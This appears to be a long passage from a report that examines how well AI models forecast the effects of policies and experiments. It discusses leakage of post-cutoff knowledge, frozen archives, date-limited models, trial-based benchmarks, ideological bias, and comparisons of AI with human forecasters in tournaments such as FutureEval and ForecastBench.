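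The clearest result among current models is a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found it by comparing the model's backtest scores with forecasts that two related OpenAI models had made in real time, using only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. In a separate comparison with models from other developers, the drop for GPT-5.5 was 0.034, which was not statistically significant, and GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.6 showed no significant drop at their own cutoffs.

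Those results don't rule out leakage, because the comparison could reliably detect only drops of at least 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. A drop of 0.04 could easily go unnoticed. The method is also poorly suited to policies, because it needs many outcomes in the months on either side of the cutoff. It measures leakage only around that date, so it can't show how much a model has memorized about a law from 1990.

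Another way to estimate leakage is to compare the model with a clean one, which has an earlier cutoff and can't have seen any of the answers. In an invented example, the first model's average Brier score is 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.17 on questions from after it. The clean model scores 0.15 and 0.18 on the same questions. Ageing knowledge and harder questions worsened the clean model's score by 0.03, so they should account for 0.03 of the first model's 0.05 increase. The other 0.02 is the estimated leakage, and adding it to 0.12 gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.14.

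This only works if the clean model's performance declines over time at the same rate as the other model's would without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is old and weak, as the clean model for Qwen3.5, they estimated leakage of 0.055. With GPT-5, which they had chosen as the closest match before looking at the results, they found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5 or in four other models. These tests, too, could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 or more. No suitable clean model exists for old policies, because it would have to be as capable as a current model without having read anything from the past few decades.

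*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), an earlier paper by Zhang and Stadie, describes a system that checks each claim in a model's written reasoning and makes the model answer again if a claim relies on later information. The resulting loss of accuracy roughly measures how much the leak had helped, and it varied between predicting share performance, basketball salaries and legal cases. But later knowledge can also change a probability without appearing in the written reasoning, and the system would miss that.

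### Saving the old web

A tester can stop leaks through search by saving web pages when the question is asked. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) did this at FutureSearch for BTF-2, the test set in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. It contains 1,417 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated in the autumn of 2025, about 23% of them on regulatory and policy actions. Each question comes with roughly 10,000 saved pages, so an AI agent can research it offline as if it were still October 2025.

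A frozen archive doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training cutoff is January 2026, appeared to use information from after October 2025 when it answered the questions, so the researchers compared only models with earlier cutoffs. Their previous test set, with questions from earlier in 2025, already predates the cutoffs of most leading models, so a frozen archive may be useful for only about a year.

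The archive may also lack a page that a forecaster needed. The researchers ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. They can't tell whether the archive was missing something, the agent reasoned badly, or the outcome was unlikely.

For policy effects, the main problem is that an archive stays useful for only a short time. Someone could save ten thousand pages on the day a law passes and wait five years for the result, but by then the leading models' training data would probably cover it. Nobody saved a comparable archive for laws from the 1990s. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching only sources with reliable dates and ranking the results by simple word matching instead of a modern search engine. This reduces leakage but also gives the forecaster worse research than it would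 have in real use.

Deleting suspicious pages can also make the test easier than the real task was. An article updated after the event may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome, and that version might have misled a forecaster at the time.

### Models that have read only old text

The most thorough remedy is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. Starting from scratch is necessary because Drinkall and colleagues found that extra training on old text does not remove what a modern model has learned about later events. Their adapted models still gave the word "COVID-19" much too high a probability for a time before the pandemic, and were too familiar with the names of future national leaders.

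Recent models of this kind are larger than the early ones but still small. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a series with a version for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The largest has 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They propose using such models to simulate how people would respond to policy changes. They conclude that avoiding later knowledge reduces performance very little, but their 2024 version averaged 58% on seven reasoning tests, compared with 69% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that models limited by date are also several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones.

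Testing forecasts of older policies requires a model trained on older text, which is scarcer and harder to clean. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. Information about the New Deal, the American economic programme of the 1930s, still leaked into it, which makes it less suitable for testing forecasts of those policies. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. Such leaks can come from misdated documents or from old books with modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues also used Anthropic's current models to train talkie for conversation, which they acknowledge gave it some modern habits.

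Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913*. They removed library stamps and catalogue entries from scanned books. To train their model to answer questions, they used responses built almost entirely from words in documents written before its 1913 cutoff. The model scored 43% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 77% for a modern model with about half as many parameters. Some of that difference comes from questions that assume modern knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between talkie and an otherwise identical modern model roughly halved.

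*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes its models' results as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. The bound shows how much predictive ability remains without hindsight, but it may be far below a leading model's ability. It would give a ministry almost no help in choosing between two current systems.

These models might be more useful for finding policies whose results have leaked into training data. A tester could ask the 2013 and 2024 versions of the same small model about laws passed in 2014. If the later version outperformed the earlier one by much more on one law than on the others, that law would be a bad choice for testing a larger model. The comparison would be imperfect, because the later version also has eleven more years of general knowledge. Zhang and Stadie list a similar test, using two equally capable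 models with different cutoffs, among the natural next steps.

### Disguising the policy

An easier remedy is to disguise the policies by removing names, dates and places. In Zhang and Stadie's formula, rewriting a question lowers w because the model is less able to connect the question with its training data. They cite research in which scores didn't drop after the cutoff when a language model had written or rewritten the questions, even though the model being tested had been trained on the underlying material. They warn that the absence of a drop doesn't prove the leakage is gone.

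Policies are especially hard to disguise because the details that a forecaster needs are often the ones that identify the policy. Anyone who has studied environmental economics would recognise the acid rain programme from the description "A large, rich country introduces tradable permits for sulphur dioxide from power plants". Removing the pollutant and the industry would hide the programme's identity, but nobody could make a sensible forecast from what was left.

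Obscure policies need less disguise, but it is hard to find enough of them with reliable results. A tester can prompt the model to describe each policy and drop the ones it can describe. But a model that can't describe a policy may still have learned from some of the later text about it, and using only a tenth of the signal gives 19% of the maximum gain.

Reporting scores for famous and obscure policies separately also helps. A model that does well only on the famous ones may be remembering their results, but it may also be drawing legitimately on the public analysis from before they took effect, which is usually more extensive for famous policies. Live tournaments avoid this ambiguity because their questions are about events that haven't happened yet, but their organisers have to wait for the answers.

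## How well does AI forecast effects that were later measured?

AI systems forecast the results of randomised trials fairly well, but there is very little evidence on how well they forecast the effects of laws. Trials are convenient for testing forecasts because researchers often publish a detailed plan before they have results. An AI can forecast the effect from the plan, and a tester who picks trials whose results are due soon doesn't have to wait years to score it. Randomisation also gives a good estimate of what would have happened without the treatment.

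### Forecasts from a trial's plan

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested six models on economics studies whose findings first became public in 2026. Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the plans of 39 studies, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked them, both without the finished papers. One of the 14,103 questions was about how much a set of pricing rules would change the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. Vivalt then looked for the matching results and kept 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The right answer to each question is the effect reported in the paper.

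The models had no web access and gave an average and several quantiles for each effect. To compare effects on test scores with effects on purchases, Vivalt divided each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. For a yes-or-no outcome that applies to half of all people, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points.

GPT-6 Astra has the latest training cutoff, so it could be tested only on the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result, which is 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome split 50-50. The table gives the mean squared error of every model and two simple benchmarks on these 862 questions.

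| Forecaster | Stated cutoff | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.035 |
| Always zero | | 0.040 |

Vivalt also subtracted the trials' sampling noise for the 538 questions with a known standard error. That lowered Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015, compared with 0.032 and 0.038 for the two benchmarks. The square root of 0.015 is about 0.12 standard deviations, or 6 percentage points for the yes-or-no outcome. This is more than twice the median error because squaring the errors gives a few large ones most of the weight in the average.

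The models did more than always guess a small positive effect, though that alone could beat these benchmarks. Four papers came out in January, before the cutoffs of some models, and their effects were much larger than the rest. Vivalt's averages imply that always guessing zero would have scored about 0.34 on those four, while GPT-5.5 scored about 0.03. The models evidently predicted from the plans that these treatments would have large effects.

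The test is much less useful for choosing between leading models. The five newer models all score between 0.021 and 0.024. When Vivalt repeated the same requests to Claude Fable 5 on a larger set of questions, the model's score changed from 0.032 to 0.030, and that difference of 0.002 is about as big as most of the gaps in the table.

### Knowing when a forecast is uncertain

Each model also gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five of the models gave ranges that contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, which is statistically consistent with 80%. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, and its ranges contained the result only 65% of the time. Errors tended to be larger where the models gave wider ranges, so a wider range is some reason to trust a forecast less.

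These ranges are for the study's estimate, but a ministry wants to know the true effect. In an invented example, a forecaster's uncertainty about the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the study's standard error is also 0.10. The 80% range is the forecast plus or minus 0.18 for the study's estimate, but only plus or minus 0.13 for the true effect. A ministry that used the wider range would overestimate the forecaster's uncertainty about the policy's effect.

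Ranking treatments by the top of their range instead of by the average forecast could also pick the wrong policies. Vivalt found that doing so would change between 21% and 40% of the top tenth. Some of the treatments that moved up might have had a real chance of a large effect, but others might have moved up only because their studies were small and noisy.

### Could the models have seen the results?

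Vivalt screened for leakage in three ways. Vivalt checked each paper's release date, then searched seminar abstracts, slides, authors' web pages and the press for earlier disclosures, and dropped any paper with even one disclosed result. Vivalt also asked the models whether they remembered any of the results. Their answers showed no recall of results from the 39 studies but did identify some from papers already excluded, so the question could detect some leakage.

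A model may still have absorbed part of a result without being able to recall it. Astra's cutoff is 30 April and its questions start in May, whereas Paleka and colleagues recommend a gap of a few months. Leakage is less of a concern for the older models. Claude Opus 4.6 has training data up to August 2025, at least eight months before any of these papers appeared, and its error was almost as low as Astra's. Even GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, beat both benchmarks. Leakage therefore can't explain most of Astra's advantage over the benchmarks.

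Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, since leaked results should produce unusually small errors. Even with up to half of the papers removed, every model's forecasts were still more accurate than using the average effect in the remaining papers as the forecast.

Plans can contain hints too. The plan for a study of racial discrimination in nursing home admissions reports differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points from a pilot. Leaving out studies with pilot findings cuts Astra's questions from 862 to 251, but its mean squared error rises only to 0.023, compared with 0.038 and 0.044 for the benchmarks. Another plan, for a school trial of an AI tutor, dates from May 2026, when the researchers already had data on how pupils had used the tutor. Vivalt removed the tables with those data, but acknowledges that researchers who had seen some results could have revised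 their plans.

### Which questions survived

Only 1,459 of the original 14,103 questions made it into the final test. Most of the others had no unique matching number in the finished paper. A legislator's question would be more like the original set than the final one, because nobody knows in advance which outcomes researchers will measure and report. Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer.

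The 862 questions contain much less information than 862 independent questions would. Two studies, on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and on nursing homes, supply 594 of them. Vivalt gives each paper equal weight to keep these two from dominating, so Astra's score is in effect an average over 21 studies. Each of the four papers with a single question counts as much as the Brazilian study, which has 319.

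The benchmarks are also weak. Predictions based on earlier research on the same treatment would be a more demanding benchmark, but Vivalt could only make that comparison using a different collection of studies, on development programmes such as cash transfers. After those effects were rescaled to match the size of the new ones, predictions from earlier research had a mean squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.021 for Astra, but the difference was not statistically significant. There were also no human forecasts for the 36 papers.

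### What people can do

The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect human forecasts of their own studies' results, hosted 100 projects between 2020 and 2024. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects, and forecasts were again scored against what the researchers found. People overestimated effects on average, as American regulators overestimated the benefits of their rules, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger.

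Academics were only slightly more accurate than other people, and expertise in the field of the study didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt also identified a group of superforecasters, and showed that the combined forecast can be improved by shrinking it towards zero and giving more weight to people with good track records. That adjusted forecast would be another simple benchmark for an AI to beat.

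A few studies compare AI and human forecasts of the same experiments, though the models they tested are now old. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched 119 human experts in forecasting the results of one large experiment on emotions and gender, but GPT-3.5 did not.

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used a less direct method on 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would after reading each version of the survey, rather than asking it for the effect. They took the difference between the simulated groups as the forecast and compared it with the difference between the real groups, for 469 effects. Many of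 the studies came out after GPT-4's training cutoff. In an earlier version of the work, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved.

A high correlation shows that the model can rank effects, but not that it gets their size right. If every forecast were three times too large, the correlation could still be perfect. Such forecasts would be good enough for choosing the most persuasive of five messages, but a ministry deciding whether a law is worth its cost also needs to know how large the effect is.

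### From trials to laws

Of the 39 studies that Vivalt first selected, 37 used randomisation. The other two examined policies that authorities had already adopted: phone bans in schools, and limits on buying sugary drinks with SNAP, the American food aid programme. Both studies compared the change over time where the policy applied with the change elsewhere, so the measured effects used to score the forecasts are only as reliable as that comparison.

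The phone-ban results came out too early to test Astra, so only the 14 questions about sugary drinks tested it on an adopted policy. Vivalt doesn't give a separate score for those questions, but does report the averages without that study. Leaving the study out raises Astra's mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.022, so Astra must have done better than usual on it. The error from always guessing zero also rises, from 0.040 to 0.042, so the effects must have been small. A good score on small effects doesn't show that Astra could forecast a policy with a large one.

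Skill at forecasting trials might not carry over to a national regulation, partly because a trial usually treats a few people and leaves the economy around them unchanged, whereas a regulation applies to everyone. In an invented example, a city coaches 1,000 of its 100,000 job seekers, and 100 more of them find work than otherwise would have. If 50 of those jobs would have gone to people without a coach, the city has gained only 50 jobs. The loss would be hard to detect in the trial because it is spread over the other 99,000 job seekers. A forecaster who correctly predicted the trial's result and applied it to a national programme would overestimate the programme's effect by at least a factor of two.

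The treatment is also less certain with a law than in a trial, where researchers decide what participants get and the plan describes it. Officials may weaken a law's requirements, as they did with the American fuel standard, and companies may comply in ways nobody expected. The forecaster has to predict all this and people's reactions, often over five or ten years.

Treaties are also hard to forecast because there are few similar cases to learn from. A model forecasting the results of a trial of reminder messages can draw on many earlier trials. To forecast the effects of a treaty on AI development, it would have to rely on treaties about other subjects, whose effects are disputed.

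The error of 0.053 also can't be converted into a margin of error for a forecast that a reporting law will cut a country's serious AI incidents by 20%. The error is a fraction of how much an outcome varies between people or firms, and a country's annual incident count is a single number with no such variation.

### Closer to policy, with weaker answers

Three other studies are closer to policy in subject, but what they count as the right answer is less reliable than a trial's result.

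The study that comes closest to testing forecasts of a policy's effect is *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It covers five rule changes on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform where users can attach fact-checking notes to posts. One change, for example, was a scheme that paid people for writing notes. The questions were whether each of four kinds of activity, including the number of notes submitted, would increase, decrease or show no real change after each rule change. Each question was asked separately for the first two weeks and for days 29 to 90, making 40 questions in total. GPT-6 Astra got 67% right. Twelve people familiar with the notes averaged 50%, and three other models scored between 39% and 53%. Always answering "increase" would have scored 40%.

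A statistical model determined the correct answer to each question. It used activity before each rule change, including the trend and the day of the week, to project activity without the change. If actual activity was more than 20% above the projection, the correct answer was "increase". Fan and colleagues chose the 20% threshold after seeing how it divided the questions among the three answers. They say their data can't show that the new rules caused the changes in activity.

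One reason for that caution is that the measured effect of the first rule change includes some of the effect of the second. The first change took effect on 7 November 2023, so its second period ran from 5 December to 4 February. On 20 December, Weibo changed the rules again and gave the notes more exposure.

The 40 questions are also far from independent. Thirteen of the 16 correct "increase" answers come from two of the five changes, so a forecaster who judged those two correctly would get a large share of the points. The results suggest that Astra is better than people with some experience at judging which way activity will move, but five events are too few to be confident. All five also happened before Astra's cutoff. Daily counts of Weibo notes are unlikely to have been prominent in its training data, but the researchers can't rule that out. When they used the models to set up a simulation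 of daily activity, the simulation's forecasts had almost no correlation with the actual ups and downs.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui et al., 2026) tested whether models can predict who gains and who loses from AI policies, using a collection of 1,260 bills, regulations, national strategies and other policies. In the largest test, a small open model with extra training on earlier policies correctly predicted whether a policy would benefit or harm an affected group in 86% of 1,331 policy-group pairs. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model without that training, scored 59%, below the 62% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

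These scores measure agreement with someone's assessment of the policy. For one set of policies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted from articles by law firms, think tanks and journalists who the writers thought would benefit. For another, a single researcher used documents to judge the effects on named organisations. The largest test combines several sources, some of them automatic. Le and colleagues acknowledge that none of these sources measures welfare, so a model can score higher by making the same mistakes as the assessors.

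Two human annotators gave the same label to 72% of 90 pairs when they could choose "benefit", "harm", "neutral" or "uncertain". They agreed on 39 of the 41 pairs for which both chose benefit or harm. Extra training may also have taught the small model patterns in the labels, which would raise its score on this test without improving its predictions of what a policy does.

Another concern is leakage, where a model has already seen information about the events it is asked to forecast. The researchers asked several models six questions about events from 2023 onwards, such as President Biden's executive order on AI. GPT-3.5 has a stated cutoff of September 2021, yet four of its six answers contained a term specific to what had happened, and five did on a second run. All six of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers contained such a term. A model can sometimes guess the term, and the researchers kept only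 the totals, so this is weak evidence of how much the models knew. It is still a good reason not to treat GPT-3.5's results on policies from 2024 as forecasts just because of its stated cutoff.

In the third study, *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which pension scheme, if any, a Chinese worker without a standard job belongs to. They checked its predictions against workers' status in a 2019 household survey, so despite the title, the study doesn't involve a policy's effect. The model scored 0.93 on workers it had not seen before, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed members and people wrongly labelled as members. On four other surveys it averaged 0.75.

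No pension rule changed in this test. The model was given each worker's past membership and years of contributions, which strongly predict current membership. If a province doubled its subsidy, a model that relies on past membership would predict almost the same enrolment as before, and the 0.93 score would not show whether that prediction was correct. The model was also given local subsidies, so someone could change the subsidy and see how the predictions change, but other differences between provinces could confound the result. Li and colleagues recommend the model for simulating policies but leave systematic tests of such changes to future work.

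### Errors that lean one way

Even a forecaster with a small average error can mislead a legislature if its errors favour one side of a political argument. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models for such bias on findings from leading economics and finance journals. The models had to say whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects, and the researchers treated the published finding as the correct answer.

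The researchers focused on questions where people who favour government intervention and people who favour markets would expect different answers, such as how a minimum wage affects hiring. Four language models identified these questions without seeing the findings, and two economics professors agreed with more than 90% of the classifications they checked. The published finding matched one side's expectation in 878 cases.

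Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the finding matched the pro-intervention view. The accuracy gap averaged 8.5 percentage points for commercial models and 14.2 for open ones. It was largest in health care (20 points) and almost absent in trade (1 point). Showing the models a worked example first didn't reliably remove the gap.

Some of this gap could arise without any ideological lean. The published finding supported the pro-intervention view in 507 of the 878 cases and the pro-market view in 371. A model that made 133 mistakes in each direction would get 36% of the pro-market cases wrong but only 26% of the pro-intervention cases, because there are more pro-intervention cases. That 10-point gap is slightly larger than the commercial models' average. The commercial models' mistakes were close to balanced, with those favouring intervention exceeding those favouring markets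 by only 2.3% of all mistakes. For the open models the figure was 7.3%, which is better evidence of a real lean.

Lee, Yun and colleagues checked whether the pro-market cases were just harder by matching 352 cases on each side by topic and difficulty. A gap of 9.5 points remained across all the models. That gap could still reflect publication patterns, because a model that had learned which kind of finding journals publish more often would favour that answer even in the matched cases.

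The direction of the lean may also be changing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, among the newest models in the study, did slightly better on the pro-market cases. Developers have since replaced all three, so a government can't assume that the model it uses today leans in either direction. It would have to test that model on policies where the two sides disagree, measuring the accuracy on each side and counting the mistakes in each direction.

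## What do forecasting tournaments with AI entrants show about policy forecasts?

In forecasting tournaments, the best AI systems are about as accurate as top human forecasters on events a few weeks or months away, including whether governments will act. The tournaments show very little about how well AI forecasts the effects of policies, because most of their questions are resolved within months and few policies have measurable effects that soon. For the questions they include, tournaments are better evidence of accuracy than backtests, because no model can have seen the answers.

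### Bots against professionals

The most direct comparison comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which AI systems, which the platform calls bots, compete with professional forecasters on the same questions. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, and a team of ten professionals answered 99 of those questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

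Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of ten bots. It picks the ten that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, since picking them by their scores on the shared questions would favour bots that got lucky there. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bot team gave probability b to what actually happened and the professionals gave it a, the bot team scores

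100 × ln(b / a).

A tie scores zero, and a negative score means the professionals did better. For example, if the bots give an event a 57% chance, the professionals give it 70%, and it happens, the bots lose about 20 points. The average gap was about that size in mid-2025 and has almost disappeared since.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
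| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This does not mean there is a 94% chance that they are equally good. The range in the table is consistent with professionals giving 70% to events that the bots put at 66%, or with the bots being better by nearly as much.

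Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 summer bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so someone who averaged every available AI forecast would have done far worse than someone who knew which ten bots to use. Metaculus can identify those ten from their scores on other questions from the same season. No bot has a comparable record on policy effects, so a ministry would have to guess which ones to trust.

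Policy effects are usually amounts, and the bots did best at forecasting amounts. In the spring they beat the professionals by 3.5 points on 21 numerical questions, but lost by 2.5 points on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5 points on nine multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns against giving these comparisons much weight because the samples are small. A year earlier, the bots had lost by 23 points on numerical questions.

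Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, in which people and bots answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, two humans took the top places and Preseen's AI came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Cup's interim standings on 20 August. He works with Preseen, but he calls Cup results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Fifty questions are too few to separate skill from luck at the top. The next Cup's final standings won't be available until 2027, because Metaculus (2026) has scheduled it to run until 1 January.

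### Humans from 2024, machines from 2026

ForecastBench has many more questions than FutureEval but compares AI with people less directly. Each round has 250 dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data, and 250 market questions, which come from forecasting platforms. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round in July 2024. The AI systems have answered later rounds, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust the scores for how hard the questions were.

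For a market question, the adjustment takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose a superforecaster gave 80% to an event that the market put at 90%, and it happened. The superforecaster's Brier score is 0.04 and the market's is 0.01, so the adjusted score is 0.03. Suppose an AI system gave 60% to a different event that the market put at 50%, and that happened too. The system's score is 0.16 and the market's is 0.25, so the adjusted score is −0.09. Lower scores are better, so the AI system has the better adjusted score despite its worse raw score. This is because it improved on the market and the superforecaster didn't. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how well different forecasters did on them.

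Systems must wait 50 days for a place on the main leaderboard because rankings on market questions are unstable before then, and they remain somewhat unstable afterwards. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, cites the Institute's finding that only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter at 50 days stay there.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-value was between 0.14 and 0.16. On dataset questions alone, seventeen entries ranked above superforecasters.

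AI matched superforecasters sooner than they had expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey the Institute published in February, the median superforecaster thought AI would pass superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028.

Cassi's system was also the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions, which the Institute considers a better test of judgement than dataset questions. Dominus calculated in August that Cassi's adjusted score was −0.022 and the superforecasters' was −0.017. But only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have settled, and Cassi's lead of 0.005 is tiny compared with the 95% range for their score, which runs from −0.035 to −0.002.

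The published index, which converts these scores to a scale from 0 to 100, could also give a false impression of decline. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts, because the index includes the average difficulty of all settled market questions and later questions were harder. This doesn't undermine Cassi's lead, since the same conversion applies to both Cassi and the superforecasters on any given day.

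### What the critics say

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim. It objects that the Institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a human record from 2024. The Institute lists this problem first among its own caveats and says that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

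Good Judgment doubts that another round would help if the Institute ran it in the same way. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone, answered many questions in a short time and hardly updated their forecasts. About eight answered each question, whereas Good Judgment's commercial teams have at least 16 members, who discuss the question and revise their answers as news arrives. The company cites experiments in which teams beat individuals. If it is right, AI may have matched superforecasters working in a hurry but still be less accurate than a team of them hired by a government.

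The complaint about the old human record does not apply to FutureEval, because its professionals compete every season on the same questions as the bots. In July 2026, Good Judgment itself cited that series as evidence that professionals had won every season "by a large margin". That fairly described the results available at the time, but six weeks later *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals had won the spring season by 1.25 points.

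The complaints about the questions are harder to dismiss. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, while Good Judgment says that most of its clients need a range of possible outcomes. The Institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026, which would make ForecastBench more like forecasting a policy's effects. Some of the market questions are also less novel than the label implies. One of the Institute's examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can approach with a climate database and some arithmetic. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but most of the questions that have settled are those with the shortest horizons.

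### Starting from the market's price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question, and some models copy it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. Copying produces a decent score because markets are fairly accurate, but that score doesn't measure the model's own skill.

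Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had checked whether the top systems did the same, and Dominus published an analysis four weeks later. The price in the instructions is ten days old when the forecasts are due. A forecaster who submitted it unchanged would score about 70.9 on the 100-point index, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better.

Dominus reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price on the due date, and none demonstrably beat it. That price is more accurate than the older one the forecasters saw. A system that copied the older price would lose to the due-date price by about 0.008 on average, so the 442 may include some systems that did no worse than the price they saw.

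The same detail makes the results for Cassi and the superforecasters more impressive. Before Dominus corrected for having run 527 tests, they were the only two that beat even the fresher price, and other people had singled both out before the analysis. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right, so copying market prices doesn't explain why Cassi's system matched them. The system could have looked up a fresher price when it submitted its forecasts, but it beat that price too.

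No market trades on how many incidents the AI Act prevents, so an AI forecaster would have to predict that without a market price to start from. The Institute runs its own baseline models on the same market questions with and without the price. Dominus found that they typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. These models have no search tools, and many are old, so the figures are weak evidence about a system that does its own research. They do show how much of a respectable score on market questions can come from other people's forecasts.

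Good Judgment also describes a test by the *Financial Times* on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and according to its own explanation of one forecast, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, for example, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was only 0.006 worse than theirs. If the Fed had left rates alone, the superforecasters' score would have been 0.15 worse than the market's. The Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so it will take a long time to find out whether such confidence reflects skill.

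### Will the bill pass, or will it work?

Many tournament questions are about policy, but the examples organisers give ask what will happen, not what difference a policy will make.

| Contest | Example | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | How many vehicles will Tesla deliver in the first quarter of 2026? | An amount |
| FutureEval | Will OpenAI file for a stock market listing before 15 March? | A company's decision |
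| ForecastBench | Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record? | A measurement |
| ForecastBench | Will Messi score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo? | A sports result |
| Metaculus Cup | Who will win the elections in Nepal? | An election |
| Metaculus Cup | Will the US attack Iran? | A government's action |
| BTF-2 | Will Brazil's lower house approve a bill on the circular economy by 31 December 2025? | Whether a policy advances |
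| BTF-2 | Will Nigeria's university staff union call a national strike of at least a week? | A union's decision |

Two of the eight questions are about whether a government or legislature will act, and none is about a policy's effect. A 2026 contest from Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, includes a question on whether the United States will enact an AI safety law or executive order that year. That question is even closer to the subject, but it is also about whether a policy will be adopted.

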